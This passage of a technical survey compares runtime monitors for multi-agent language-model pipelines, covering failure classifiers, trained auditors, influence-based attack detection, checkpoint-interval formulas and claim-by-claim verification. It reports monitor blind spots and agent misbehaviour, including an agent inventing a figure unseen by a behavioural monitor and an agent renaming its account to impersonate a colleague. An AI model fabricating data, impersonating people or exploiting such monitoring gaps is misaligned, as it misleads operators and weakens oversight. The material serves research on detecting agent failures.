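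These patterns are partly specific to the tasks and domain the classifier was trained on. The τ²-Bench classifier's AUROC was 0.94 on a random sample of runs and 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. When Advani trained similar classifiers on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, their AUROC was below 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain, a simpler version reached 0.79 to 0.83. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, not to stop agents automatically. It scores finished runs, so in a pipeline it would fit best at a handoff, where an agent reports that its part is complete.

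### Warning before the run ends

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) scores a run after every step. It trains on only the final result of each past run, so nobody has to mark where the fault occurred. The developer chooses a horizon *H*, and the system learns to estimate the probability that the run will end in failure within *H* more steps. With *H* = 3, the training labels mark the last four steps of each failed run as positive and all other steps as negative. With no limit on *H*, every step of a failed run is positive.

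At run time, software converts each step into a fixed record of the action, tool and result. PrefixGuard sorts the step into one of 16 or 32 learned event types, and a small recurrent network updates the risk estimate. The computation per step does not grow with the length of the run. Huang and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm.

| Benchmark | Failed runs flagged, *H* = 3 | Run remaining, *H* = 3 | Failed runs flagged, no limit | Run remaining, no limit |
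|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51.4% | 3.5% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 16.5% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench | 74.1% | 5.9% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench | 96.4% | 22.4% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

"Run remaining" is the average share of a failed run left when the first alarm is raised, counting missed failures as zero. Between 7% and 13% of successful runs triggered a false alarm, and the rate exceeded the 10% target in every τ²-Bench setting.

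PrefixGuard's main advantage over the older methods in the same tests was that it raised alarms earlier. A classical anomaly detector fitted only to successful runs flagged every failed run on three of the four benchmarks, but with just 4% to 8% of the run remaining, which is a step or two before the end of an average 37-step TerminalBench run. Two other detectors trained on successful runs missed most failures on nearly every benchmark. Outcome labels alone do not explain the difference, because another network learned from the same labels but received only the name and status of the tool used at each step, and on average its alarms also came with no more than 12% of the run remaining. Huang and colleagues attribute PrefixGuard's advantage to combining outcome labels with full records of each step.

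However, the lead time is counted back from the end of the run, so it does not show how quickly PrefixGuard detects a fault. An alarm with 60% of the run remaining could even come before anything has gone wrong. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so PrefixGuard could have learned that certain tasks usually fail. That would help decide which runs to watch closely, but it would not identify an output to hold back. The researchers did not test PrefixGuard on new tasks or agents, and Advani's results suggest that performance would drop.

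A classifier trained on outcomes also misses problems that the outcome labels leave out. PrefixGuard checked 265 successful retail runs against five explicit rules and found violations in 21. The labels in a pipeline's own records can be even less reliable. If nobody noticed a wrong cost figure in an earlier report, the operator would have filed that run as a success, and the classifier would learn to treat similar runs as healthy.

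### A plausible wrong number

Whether any of these methods catches the Researcher's incorrect figure of $30 million depends on how the error arose. If the accounts tool returned $40 million and the Researcher miscopied it, the agent's behaviour may look normal. In one of Dubey's runs, an agent invented a figure and the behavioural monitor's score did not change.

A numeric grounding check has a better chance of catching a wrong figure. Dubey's version requires every sum of money in an agent's output to match a tool result or an arithmetic combination of tool results. If the tool returned only revenue of $50 million and costs of $40 million, the check flags $30 million because it is neither of those figures nor their sum or difference. With a longer set of accounts, a wrong number is more likely to match by chance, since twenty figures have 190 pairwise sums and 190 differences. In a test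 that provoked agents into inventing inputs, the check caught 6 of 11 cases and flagged none of the 9 healthy runs.

Now suppose the Researcher opened the previous year's accounts, where costs really were $30 million. The tool result contains the figure, the Analyst's subtraction is correct, and the agents made every required call. A check that uses only data from this run cannot detect that the figure is from the wrong year. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect a plausible wrong value from an agent's activity alone, because that activity contains no evidence of the error.

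Catching this error requires a reference from outside the run, such as the company's ledger or a filing for the correct year. A rule could then compare the two figures in about the time StateMirror takes to look up a file. But the reference must be independent of the agent's source. If the rule uses the same outdated accounts, the figures will match at $30 million and the report will pass.

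## Auditors that read a run as it unfolds

Code can match a figure against a ledger, but it cannot detect that a search agent has answered the wrong question or that a tester has misread its own test results. To catch such errors, a monitor has to process the meaning of what the agents wrote. An online auditor does this after every step, reading the run so far and deciding whether to let it continue or raise an alarm. Some online auditors are language models trained for the job, and others use smaller models to compare the outputs of several agents. Both kinds are slower than checks that need no language model, and auditors that compare outputs must also wait for those outputs.

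### Judging a run before it ends

Most research on agent failures is about diagnosing finished runs. The judge receives the whole trace, knows that the run failed, and names one step and one agent as the cause. An online auditor has to decide after every step whether anything is wrong, without seeing later steps or the outcome. Someone diagnosing the finished financial report can start from the wrong profit margin and trace it back to the Researcher. An auditor at the first handoff has only the $30 million figure and perhaps the accounts.

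*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models under these conditions. Each model gave a verdict after every step, and a run counted as flagged if any verdict was an alarm. GPT-4.1 flagged 86% of healthy runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate of the large models, flagged 43%. The runs averaged 11.5 steps, so if errors were independent, the false-alarm rates per step were roughly 16% and 5%.

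The large models also raised alarms too early in failing runs. In one mathematics run, the agents made the decisive mistake at step 6, but GPT-4.1 flagged a tool call at step 3 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged the tool's result at step 4, when the agents could still have reached the right answer.

### The decisive error

An auditor that flagged every mistake would stop many runs that needed no help, since agents correct a good share of their own errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor to look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. For a failed run, their formula amounts to

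*decisive step = the smallest k for which some correction of step k, followed by some continuation, leads to success*.

They also describe it as the earliest error that no later step could have repaired, which can be a different step. In the financial report, correcting the Researcher's figure would have saved the run, so the formula gives the Researcher's step. But the Reviewer could still have opened the accounts and fixed the figure, so the error became irreparable only when the Reviewer approved the report. The Researcher's step is more useful for containment, because the Analyst and the Writer have already built on the error by the time the Reviewer approves the report. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses a third definition, the first critical error that the agent never corrects.

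A run may also have several steps where a correction would prevent failure. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AgentForesight, changed an action or a tool response in recorded runs and let the agents continue from there. When the original run had failed, 85.7% of the continuations with verified outcomes succeeded. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit, so the figure does not measure the effect of the corrections. But it suggests that many failures were still avoidable when the edit was made, which makes it harder to justify naming any single step as the cause.

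### How AgentForesight's auditor was trained

Zhang and colleagues built AFTraj-2K to train an auditor, which required both healthy runs and failed runs with the decisive error marked. Dubey tested the behavioural monitor on this collection. It contains 2,272 runs by small teams of agents, such as a code writer with a tester, a mathematics solver with a verifier, or a manager with a search assistant. All the agents used GPT-5.4-mini.

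In each of the 1,158 safe runs, the final answer matched the reference, no tool call failed, and a GPT-5.4 judge found every step on track. These selection criteria exclude runs in which the agents made a mistake and recovered, so the safe runs contain fewer mistakes than ordinary successful ones. An auditor will probably raise more false alarms in practice than it does on these runs.

The 1,114 unsafe runs came from two sources:

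- **Injected errors.** The researchers took a safe run, rewrote one step to contain a fault, and kept the result only if the run then failed. In one coding run, every test passed, but the rewritten tester invented an edge-case problem and rejected the code. The position of the decisive error is known because the researchers put it there.
- **Natural failures.** Five calls to GPT-5.4 proposed candidate steps. Three more calls checked whether each candidate was a real error, caused the failure and was the earliest such error. At least two of the three had to answer yes to every question.

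About two thirds of the failures were injected, including all the coding failures and most of the mathematics failures. Most failures on research tasks were natural.

Training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had two stages. The first stage used pairs of partial runs that differed by one step. The right verdict was to continue if the run ended just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm naming the step and the agent if the run included it. This stage trained the model to give right verdicts a higher probability than wrong ones, so it had to learn what changed at that step.

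The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. The model earned 1 point for correctly deciding to continue and lost 1 point for a false alarm or a missed error. A correct alarm earned it up to 1 point, depending on how close the step it named was to the decisive error and whether it named the right agent.

Both training stages improved the auditor's score. Zhang and colleagues tested each version with Exact-F1, which combines the share of failed runs whose decisive step the auditor names exactly with the share of alarms that name the right step. The model scored 21% untrained, 36% with the first stage alone, 50% with the second alone, and 66% with both. On research tasks, the second stage alone scored lower than the first alone (19% compared with 32%), but the two together scored 49%.

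### Fewer false alarms but more missed failures

The trained auditor, AgentForesight-7B, beat every larger model on Exact-F1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came second with 47%. The rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply these counts for the 332 test runs:

| Auditor | Failed runs: right step | Failed runs: wrong step | Failed runs: no alarm | Safe runs flagged | Time per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
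| AgentForesight-7B | 97 of 163 | 28 | 38 | 4 of 169 | 1.0 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 of 163 | 54 | 21 | 73 of 169 | 25.8 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 of 163 | 82 | 19 | 145 of 169 | 3.6 s |

The small auditor's main advantage is that it rarely interrupts a healthy run. It missed more failures than the large models, 38 compared with about 20, but the large models' extra detections are worth less than they appear because a model that flags most healthy runs will also flag many failing ones by chance. Reading the content seems to help a great deal. AgentForesight-7B raised an alarm in 77% of the failed test runs, whereas Dubey's behavioural monitor caught about 5% of the failures in the same collection.

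Four false alarms in 169 runs is a rate of 2.4%, although a true rate as high as 6% would also fit the data. Three came from mathematics runs in which a verifier reached a wrong conclusion but soon corrected it. Because the filters removed many runs that recovered from mistakes, this kind of false alarm would probably be more common in a working pipeline.

AgentForesight-7B led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 30 percentage points on coding and 27 on mathematics, where most failures were injected, but by only 7 on research tasks, where most were natural. The injected errors were of just three types for coding and four for mathematics, and the auditor had trained on errors of the same types. Research tasks may also be harder to audit, but 49% is a safer guide than 66% to how well the auditor would locate natural errors.

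On Who&When, a separate collection of only failed runs, AgentForesight-7B scored 57.7% for identifying the decisive step and GPT-4.1 scored 38.1%. These percentages appear to have different denominators, since 57.7% matches 15 of 26 runs and 38.1% matches 16 of 42. If each score counts only the runs in which the auditor raised an alarm, the two found about the same number of decisive steps, and AgentForesight-7B raised no alarm on more of the failures.

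Zhang and colleagues also report an average "step shift" of 0.59 for AgentForesight-7B, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Step shift measures how far the step an auditor names is from the decisive error, not how long the auditor takes to raise an alarm. An auditor that correctly blamed step 3 would have a shift of zero even if it raised the alarm at step 12, nine steps after the error.

AgentForesight-7B returns verdicts fast enough for many pipelines. It took 1.03 seconds per verdict on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor, and 4.73 seconds on a smaller one. In the financial pipeline, it could check the Researcher's output while the Analyst was still early in its work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 25.8 seconds, would finish after the Analyst had handed its work to the Writer.

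### Learning from outcomes alone

Marking decisive errors takes a lot of work, and the marks can be disputed. An operator can instead train an auditor on records that show only whether each run succeeded, as Huang and colleagues did with PrefixGuard. This kind of auditor predicts failure but doesn't identify the step that causes it.

An auditor trained on run outcomes can be better than AgentForesight-7B at the simpler task of predicting whether a run will fail. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang and colleagues retested AgentForesight-7B on AFTraj-2K and counted only alarms raised before the final step. It classified 77.1% of the runs correctly. Three older methods, retrained on outcome labels, reached 85% to 89%, and the paper's new auditor reached about 91%. Training repeatedly adjusts the new auditor's internal weights to make its predictions worse, then teaches it to predict correctly despite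 the adjustment. Without this training method it still reached 90% to 91%, so fine-tuning a language model on outcomes accounts for nearly all of the result on this collection.

An auditor that predicts outcomes well may still have to wait for evidence. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate how relevant each turn of failed runs and conversations was to the failure. Across five datasets, only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. The models rated the turns in hindsight, so some of the highly relevant turns would have looked harmless at the time. An alarm halfway through a run must therefore often rest on general signs of risk, such as a difficult task, rather than a visible mistake.

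The usual way to train on outcomes is to give every partial run the label of the finished run. The opening turns of a failed run then count as failing, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Baidya and colleagues add a component that learns which turns matter. It gives each turn *k* a risk score *sₖ* and a weight *πₖ*, and predicts the outcome from the weighted average

*r = Σ πₖ sₖ*,

where the weights add up to 1. Only the outcome is labelled, so training shifts weight towards the turns that best distinguish failed runs from successful ones. The weights depend on the whole run, which a live monitor doesn't have, so another small network learns to estimate them from the turns so far. The final risk estimate combines this evidence with the usual prediction.

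The usual prediction rises early but is less accurate than the evidence component, which is late. On BETOLD, a set of appointment-booking conversations, the evidence component alone had a best accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the combined version's 79.7%. But it scored 0.12 on a measure that rewards accurate alerts for coming early, compared with 0.51 for the combined version.

A separate policy decides when to raise the alarm. The operator chooses a number α between 0 and 1, and the policy aims to maximise

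*α × accuracy − (1 − α) × cost of delay*.

Suppose that waiting one more step would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 70% to 80% but add a delay penalty of 0.05. If accuracy has weight α and delay has weight 1 − α, waiting is worthwhile when 0.10α is greater than 0.05(1 − α), which means α must be above one third. Baidya and colleagues trained one policy that covers the whole range of α, so an operator can ask for earlier or later alerts without retraining it. On all five datasets, alerts came later as α increased.

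Their monitor took 34 to 112 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.9 to 3.8 seconds for GPT-5.2 prompted to estimate the chance of failure. At its best, the monitor was about as accurate as the selected large model on AppWorld (78.8% versus 78.5%) and slightly less accurate on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks (94.3% versus 96.6%). However, its training gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight, which suits few pipelines. Baidya and colleagues also did not test whether the monitor works on agents built with models absent from its training data.

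### Following meaning from stage to stage

An auditor can read every step and still accept each one, because later steps, like the Analyst's subtraction, are often correct given their input. Some monitors therefore compare different agents' outputs to find where the run departed from its evidence.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a monitor of this type called CHARM. It watches a five-stage pipeline that formulates a query, retrieves documents, reasons about them, uses tools and writes an answer. After each stage, it computes three warning scores between 0 and 1:

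| Signal | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether the retrieved documents support the new output | 0.4 |
| Drift | How far the meaning has moved since earlier stages | 0.4 |
| Confidence | Whether the model has become more confident than earlier stages would predict | 0.2 |

CHARM raises an alarm when the weighted total reaches 0.55. No single signal can contribute more than 0.4, so at least two must point to a problem. CHARM can measure drift and rising confidence only by comparison with an earlier stage. Even when a stage flatly contradicts the evidence, CHARM may therefore not raise an alarm until a second signal appears a stage or more later.

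In the financial report, the evidence check might find that the accounts do not support costs of $30 million. But a sentence with that figure means almost the same as one with $40 million, so the drift score could stay low. Unless the Researcher also became unusually confident, CHARM would probably let the figure through.

Mishra tested CHARM on 1,500 runs with planted errors. CHARM caught 89.4% of them within one stage of the error, and the rest before the final stage. It also flagged 5.3% of clean runs. The average alarm came at stage 2.1, counted from the start of the pipeline. Mishra planted most errors in the retrieved documents or the first reasoning step, so the typical detection delay was probably about one stage or less.

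The checks added an average of 215 milliseconds per stage, or about 1.1 seconds over all five. Most of that time went to checks other than the evidence check. On HotpotQA, the evidence check alone took 74 milliseconds and caught 61% of the errors. Adding the drift check raised this to 79% in 142 milliseconds, and the full system caught 92.5%. When each agent takes several seconds, the computing time matters less than having to wait for a later stage.

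CHARM caught real errors less often than planted ones. When Mishra applied it to 50 runs that had failed without a planted error, it flagged 38. The other 12 went wrong only in the final answer, so no later stage could reveal the problem. Catching such cases would need a check on the answer itself. When Mishra added false documents that closely resembled the correct one, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

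### Following influence between agents

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly agents affect one another instead of checking whether their claims are true. Its monitor covers four channels: messages, shared memory, tools and the way agents carry out their work. For each pair of agents, it estimates conditional transfer entropy, which is how much the first agent's activity helps predict what the second does next, beyond what the second's own history predicts.

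CASPIAN collects the estimates in a table of who influences whom and updates it every turn. It then computes the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

*g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁*.

One pattern tends to dominate in healthy collaboration, so the gap stays wide. The gap shrinks during a cascade because the second pattern catches up with the first as influence grows. CASPIAN flags a possible cascade when λ₁ and the sum of the two values have both risen since the previous turn and the gap has narrowed, so it can't flag one on the first turn.

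CASPIAN can raise an alarm on that same turn if influence could travel along a path with no weak link. The rule also requires either spread across channels or a "phase shift", defined as a relative change in λ₂/λ₁ that exceeds the absolute change. This ratio is below 1 unless the two values are equal, so its relative change exceeds its absolute change whenever the gap narrows. As published, the phase-shift test is therefore almost always met once CASPIAN suspects a cascade, so it adds little protection against false alarms.

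If no sufficiently strong path exists, CASPIAN waits for a window of 1/*g* turns, rounded up, and raises an alarm if its suspicion held for at least half of them. A gap *g* of 0.5 gives a window of 2 turns, 0.2 gives 5, and 0.1 gives 10. The wait is longest when the patterns of influence are most closely coupled. The financial pipeline has only four turns, so a five-turn window would never finish.

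Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on simulated attacks, using agent teams built with four frameworks. The table shows results for AutoGen with each method set to flag 5% of benign cases:

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Caught within five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, current turn only | 41% | 22% |
| Judge, last 5 turns | 53% | 34% |
| Judge, last 10 turns | 61% | 44% |
| Judge, finished run | 71% | – |
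| CASPIAN | 87% | 79% |

In Venkatesh and colleagues' results, the judge with the longest window caught the most attacks early, although they argue that a longer window makes a judge slower to respond. Reading further back uses history that already exists, so it takes more computing time but no extra turns. A judge does respond later when it must wait for new turns to confirm a suspicion.

CASPIAN's computation adds less than 1% to the running time, but five turns can be a long detection delay. If each turn took 20 seconds, an alarm 100 seconds after the attack would count as early under this measure, but the financial report takes only 80 seconds. Detection was also slower in some systems, including MetaGPT, where CASPIAN caught between 63% and 69% of attacks within five turns, depending on the type of attack and the test set.

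These results may not carry over to accidental errors. An attack often changes which agents influence one another, for example by making one agent's output redirect all the others. A wrong cost figure from the Researcher would leave the table of influence much the same, because the Analyst depends on that figure just as heavily whether it is right or wrong. CASPIAN is better suited to attacks and runaway loops than to a single plausible mistake in a chain.

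### How much of the skill comes from the labels

A method can score well at naming the decisive step without reading the run. Naagarajan and Streif compared methods for this task with rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Their own method, which uses an agent's internal activations, scored 31%, 53% and 12% on the same sets.

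The cause was the way the runs were labelled. Most of these failures were omissions, where no step had made success impossible, so the labels marked the point where the agent gave up, usually at or near the end. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge about this convention, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. The judge could already follow the runs but had used a different definition of the decisive step. On the minority of failures where replaying the run confirmed a decisive step, the positional rules did little better than chance.

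They recommend reporting the gain over the best positional rule:

*positional lift = the method's accuracy − the best rule's accuracy*.

A method that is right 70% of the time has a lift of 58 points if the best rule is right 12% of the time, but −26 points if the rule is right 96% of the time. Only six of the 30 comparisons in the audit showed a clear gain, and all six involved judges that looked for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. However, some published systems did much better than the rules on agent runs. On one part of Who&When, the best system was right 52% of the time, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

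AgentForesight-7B probably has real skill by this standard, although Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with positional rules. An online auditor cannot use the rule of naming the last step, because that step can't be identified while the run is still going. It could still learn that coding errors tend to come late in a run and research errors early. But an auditor that relied on such patterns would also flag many safe runs, and AgentForesight-7B flagged only 4 of 169 safe runs. Even if it located the decisive step in only 15 of about 43 Who&When runs, its 35% accuracy would be well above the 12% and 16% that the best positional rules reached on that benchmark's two parts.

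Labels that mark one decisive step can also leave out other errors. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of 143 runs in TRAIL, another collection, had more than one marked error, with an average of four. An auditor that flags a real error other than the labelled one would lose points, even if its alarm would have helped. In a similar case from AFTraj-2K, a manager agent answered "Yes" to a question without any evidence and repeated the answer one step later. The label marks the repetition, so AgentForesight-7B's alarm on the first answer counted as a mistake. Of the model's 28 alarms that named the wrong step, 21 were off by one step.

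About half the runs in the AFTraj-2K test set failed, and AgentForesight-7B's alarms would also be less reliable in a pipeline where failures are rarer. If the auditor flagged failing and successful runs at the same rates as in the test, and 5% of runs failed, about 63% of its alarms would come from failing runs. If 1% failed, only about 25% would. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share would be about 10% even if 5% of runs failed. For this reason Naagarajan and Streif, like Advani, recommend using such a detector to choose which runs a person reviews.

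## Where to check, how often, and when to call a slower monitor

Every check takes time and model calls. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured five ways of using language models to verify an agent's output. Checking one output once multiplied the running time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. Few operators can accept that at every step, so they have to choose how often to check, which agents to watch and which cases to pass to a slower monitor.

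### The best interval between checks

Before agent pipelines existed, supercomputer engineers studied how often to check for silent errors. For example, a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory, and the program carries on with a wrong number and no error message. The usual protection is to check the program's state at intervals and save a copy, called a checkpoint, each time the check passes. When a check fails, the program returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since.

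Let *W* be the seconds of work between checks, *V* the time for one check, *C* the time for one save, and λ the number of faults per second. Checking and saving cost (*V* + *C*)/*W* for each second of work. The chance of a fault in an interval is about λ*W*. The check finds the fault only at the end of the interval, so the program must repeat all *W* seconds. This adds λ*W*² seconds per interval, or λ*W* for each second of work. The total is

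*waste = (V + C)/W + λW*.

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*W = √((V + C)/λ)*

and a minimum waste of 2√(λ(*V* + *C*)). Suppose that checking and saving take 5 seconds together and that a fault occurs once every 2,000 seconds on average. The best interval is then √(5 × 2,000), or 100 seconds, which is five steps of 20 seconds.

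| Interval | Checking and saving | Repeated work | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 25% | 1% | 26% |
| 50 s | 10% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 100 s | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 s | 2.5% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 400 s | 1.25% | 20% | 21.25% |

The interval doesn't have to be exact, since halving or doubling it adds only 2.5 points of waste. Checking after every step is wasteful because nearly all of those checks find nothing.

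The formula is adapted from one that J. W. Young published in 1974 for crashes, which a system notices at once. A crash destroys half an interval's work on average, so Young's best interval is longer, at √(2*C*/λ). When *C* is 5 seconds, that is 141 seconds instead of 100. *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) extended Young's formula to silent errors by adding a check before every save. *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) derives the simplest version.

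Saving checkpoints without checking for errors first can leave no good copy to restore. In *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) modelled a supercomputer that keeps its three latest checkpoints. When each save took 10 minutes, the risk of losing every good copy during a ten-day job was 1 in 2,617. Making saves ten times faster raised the risk to about one half, because the best interval between saves became shorter and the three copies often covered too little time to include one from before the error.

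Checks and saves can also run at different rates. Saving an agent's transcript takes almost no time, while a judge takes seconds, so a pipeline can save at every handoff and check less often. After an alarm, the monitor has to test the saved states to find the last good one. In one of the 2013 examples, a save took 6 seconds and a check took 100, and the least wasteful pattern had one check for every three saves. If saving is the slow part, several checks per save are better. The 2017 chapter gives the best number as about √(*C*/*V*), where *C* is the time per save and *V* the time per check. That means two checks per save when a save takes four times as long as a check.

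An interval of 100 seconds is longer than the financial pipeline's 80-second run, so with faults that rare, the formula gives a single check at the end, provided that the check can send the report back. If a fault occurred every 400 seconds, the best interval would be about 45 seconds. Checking after every second agent would then waste roughly 18 seconds per run, compared with 21 for one check at the end and 24 for a check after every agent.

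### Why agent pipelines need shorter intervals

The formula assumes that a check catches every error, however old it is. *Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that checks catch every error. It gives each detector its own overhead and recall, and works out which detectors to use and how much work to run before each. But an agent's error, unlike a flipped bit, gets harder to recognise as other agents restate it. Long intervals between checks therefore have a further drawback, because some errors will be too well hidden by the time the monitor runs.

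A small extension of the formula can include this cost. Suppose that recall falls by *d* for each second since the fault, and that a missed fault costs *L* seconds of later work. A fault is *W*/2 seconds old, on average, when the check runs, so the extra misses add about λ*LdW*/2 to the waste. The best interval becomes

*W = √[(V + C) / (λ(1 + dL/2))]*.

The judge that Singh and Pawar tested lost about 7 points of recall per handoff, which makes *d* 0.0035 with 20-second steps. If a missed fault wastes half an hour of later work, the best interval drops from 100 seconds to 49, or between two and three steps. Part of the decline came from errors that were no longer in the text, so the true *d* is probably smaller. At half that rate, the best interval would be 62 seconds.

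Coding agents offer some evidence that old errors are hard to notice. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents build software in stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When it did, it repaired the error in 34 of 50 cases. The agents' own tests also became more misleading after a failure. After a successful stage, 28.7% of the stages that passed the agent's tests had in fact failed, compared with 75.5% after a failed stage. Much of that increase must come from the earlier error itself, which makes the next stage more likely to fail however good the tests are. Even so, a pass on the agent's own tests gives an operator weaker evidence of success when an earlier fault is still present.

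An example from *Failure as a Process* (2026) shows how little time a monitor can have. At step 2, a coding agent tried to enter a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had committed to building a website in the wrong folder, but the first error message didn't appear until step 23. A monitor that checked the current folder every five steps would have caught the mistake at step 5, while one that waited for an error message would have been 21 steps late.

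Agents' faults also don't arrive at the steady rate the formula assumes. Harder steps are more likely to go wrong, and repeating one with the same model may produce the same mistake. The interval is therefore a good guide to how many checks a run can justify, but not to where they should go.

### Which agents to watch

Faults often enter early. In the 95 failed runs examined in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. The labelling method partly explains this result, because the researchers told a language model to mark the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the model chose an earlier step than the one human annotators had called decisive. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of security flaws in code written by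 agents, also found that failures often begin early and survive later handoffs. It recommends checking where defects first arise as well as at the final review. Singh and Pawar's results support this advice, since their gates caught most errors at the first handoff and few at the last.

Ro and colleagues reached a different ranking. They introduced faults into individual agents in more than 100 workflows and measured how much each fault damaged the final result. Faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, while those in between did the least. Later agents often corrected errors made in the middle, but no agent came after the last one to correct its errors. Agents that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable, but the number of agents that used an agent's output made little difference.

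The paper turns this ranking into a simple rule that checks the last agent, then the first, then the others in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget runs out. With the same budget, this rule led to more accurate results than random or evenly spaced checks. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so the share of errors that later agents correct may differ in current pipelines.

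The two kinds of advice are compatible because they concern different parts of a check's value:

*value = chance of a fault × damage it does × chance that the check leads to a correction*.

Ro and colleagues measured the damage, while Singh and Pawar measured something close to the last factor. A check on the Reviewer's output can catch the Reviewer's own mistakes, such as a garbled table, which nothing later will catch. But it's a poor way to catch the Researcher's $30 million figure, which has by then become an "excellent" margin. If the budget allows two checks, the first handoff and the finished report are good choices, and each check should look for different faults.

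Hubs are also worth checking, even though Ro and colleagues found that the number of outputs had little effect. Xie and colleagues counted how many agents an error reached, and an error in the hub reached them all. Ro and colleagues measured whether the final answer was wrong, and a fault can make the answer wrong without spreading widely. A hub that collects the other agents' results has many inputs as well as many outputs, so it ranks high whether agents are ranked by inputs or by outputs.

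Actions with outside effects need a check wherever the agent is in the pipeline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the new account name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Checking before each of those two actions would have covered all the outside damage. Checking every five steps would have taken about 20 checks and could still have missed both.

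### Checking claims instead of whole messages

A monitor can also save effort by checking only the parts of a message that need it. The message-checking layer that Xie and colleagues built sits between agents and splits each message into single claims. A small language model compares every claim with a record of claims that the layer has already confirmed, and sorts it into one of three groups:

- **Confirmed:** the record supports the claim, so it passes.
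- **Contradicted:** the record conflicts with the claim, so the layer holds the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it.
- **Uncertain:** the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

The operator chooses one of three policies for uncertain claims. The Speed policy passes them on with a warning label. The Balanced policy verifies claims from agents that combine results or make decisions, and labels the rest. The Strict policy verifies all uncertain claims. Verification means searching a knowledge base and asking GPT-4o mini to decide. If a sender keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the layer eventually removes the claim and lets the rest of the message through so that the pipeline doesn't stall.

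Xie and colleagues tested the policies against planted false claims in three frameworks:

| Policy | Runs free of the false claim | Tokens per good run | Time per good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Balanced | 93% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Strict | 94% | 57,610 | 218 s |

A good run has a usable result and no trace of the false claim. In a separate test, unprotected runs used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds, but almost none stayed free of the claim. Even the Speed policy therefore adds substantial overhead. Moving from Speed to Balanced takes about 2,400 extra tokens for each percentage point of protection, and moving from Balanced to Strict takes nearly 27,000.

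The averages include attacks that inserted the claim as a plain message, which usually failed even without protection. Against the two kinds of disguised attack alone, the policies protected about 86%, 90% and 93% of runs.

The benefit of the Balanced policy depends on the pipeline's shape, and the policy offers little in a system without hubs. In AutoGen, a mesh, it used almost exactly as many tokens as Speed, which suggests that it found few hubs to verify. In LangGraph, a star, it used about as many as Strict and raised protection from 58% to 86% when the attack cited company policy, so verifying hubs clearly helped in that case.

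Working claim by claim also kept more runs usable. A guardrail that checked whole messages kept 79% of runs free of the false claim, but only 11% ended with a usable, uninfected result, compared with 88% under the Speed policy.

The layer would treat the Researcher's $30 million figure as uncertain, because the record contains nothing about costs when the first message arrives. Speed would pass the figure on with a label, and so would Balanced, since the Researcher is not a hub. The label would probably do little, given Gong and colleagues' results. Only Strict would verify the figure, and it would catch the error only if the knowledge base included the right accounts. A developer could fix this by having Balanced also verify claims from any agent that brings in outside data.

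### What a slower judge adds

Escalation means passing a doubtful case from a fast monitor to a slower and better one, or to a person. A monitor that runs in milliseconds can screen every step, so the slower monitor or the person has to read only the steps that look suspicious.

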